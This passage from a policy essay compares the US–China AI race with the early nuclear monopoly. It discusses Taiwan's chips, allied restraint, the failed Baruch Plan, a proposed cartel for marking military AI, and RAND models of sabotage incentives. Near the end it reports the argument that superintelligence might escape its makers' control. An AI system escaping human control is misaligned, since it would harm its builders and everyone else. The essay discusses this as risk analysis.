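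Allies restrained the United States in the 1950s because it needed their airfields and because the Soviet army could have occupied their countries. Taiwan has a comparable place in the AI rivalry because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. An American attack on Chinese data centers could lead to a war over Taiwan that cost the United States the chips its own lead depends on. But Taiwan could also draw the two countries into a war, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make that more likely.

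Spreading data centers among allies would also give the leader spare capacity abroad. Mueller suggests that even a coalition that excluded China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if China thought the other members would restrain the United States, as Attlee tried to do in December 1950.

Negotiated control is the remedy with the weakest record, since the Baruch Plan failed. AI is in some ways harder to control by agreement than atomic weapons were. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in their chapter that civilian and military AI are so alike and so closely mixed that inspectors could not check either without learning a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems recognizable, for example by special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing markets. The cartel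 would be much less restrictive than the Baruch Plan because it would not stop anyone from building AI systems.

Two RAND models suggest why agreement is hard to reach. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both do it. Adding decisive weapons or the option of striking first makes matters worse. In the second model, incentives will favor speed until the states can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks. These results depend on the payoffs the modelers chose. A government that thought sabotage would probably lead to nuclear war would value it much less, which could change the results.

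*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The hope, as in NSC 5440, is that neither side needs to attack if neither thinks it is about to lose everything.

A shared limit on how capable AI systems may become would need a measure that both governments accepted, and AI is harder to define and measure than the uranium that negotiators discussed in 1946. But such a limit would have one advantage over the Baruch Plan, because it would bind the leading state first. The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union to give up the bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

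### Where the comparison misleads

The American nuclear monopoly ended with a single event, the Soviet test. AI has improved in many steps, and a state that is behind on one can catch up on the next. If that continues, there may never be a last chance to act. The nuclear comparison fits better if an intelligence explosion would make a lead of months permanent, but nobody knows whether it would.

The nuclear comparison also makes AI look more like a weapons program than it is. American companies build the leading models, mostly for paying customers, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless. Being commercial may not protect AI development for long, and it will not reassure a rival that sees no difference between a company and its government. The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to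 $200 million to AI companies, and Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

The atomic bomb also had no aims of its own, so Truman's advisers never had to consider that the American arsenal might act against the United States. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence might escape its makers' control, in which case the country that won the race would be harmed along with everyone else. If the two governments came to share this fear, they would have a reason to slow down together that Washington and Moscow lacked in 1946. The same fear could also make a state more willing to attack, since it would be trying to prevent a disaster as well as a defeat.

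Finally, the comparison assumes that the rival is racing, as the Soviet Union certainly was from August 1945. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could change its mind. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this is already close to case (a), where the loser can expect almost nothing from the future, and it may have adopted that belief without first finding out what its rival is trying to do.
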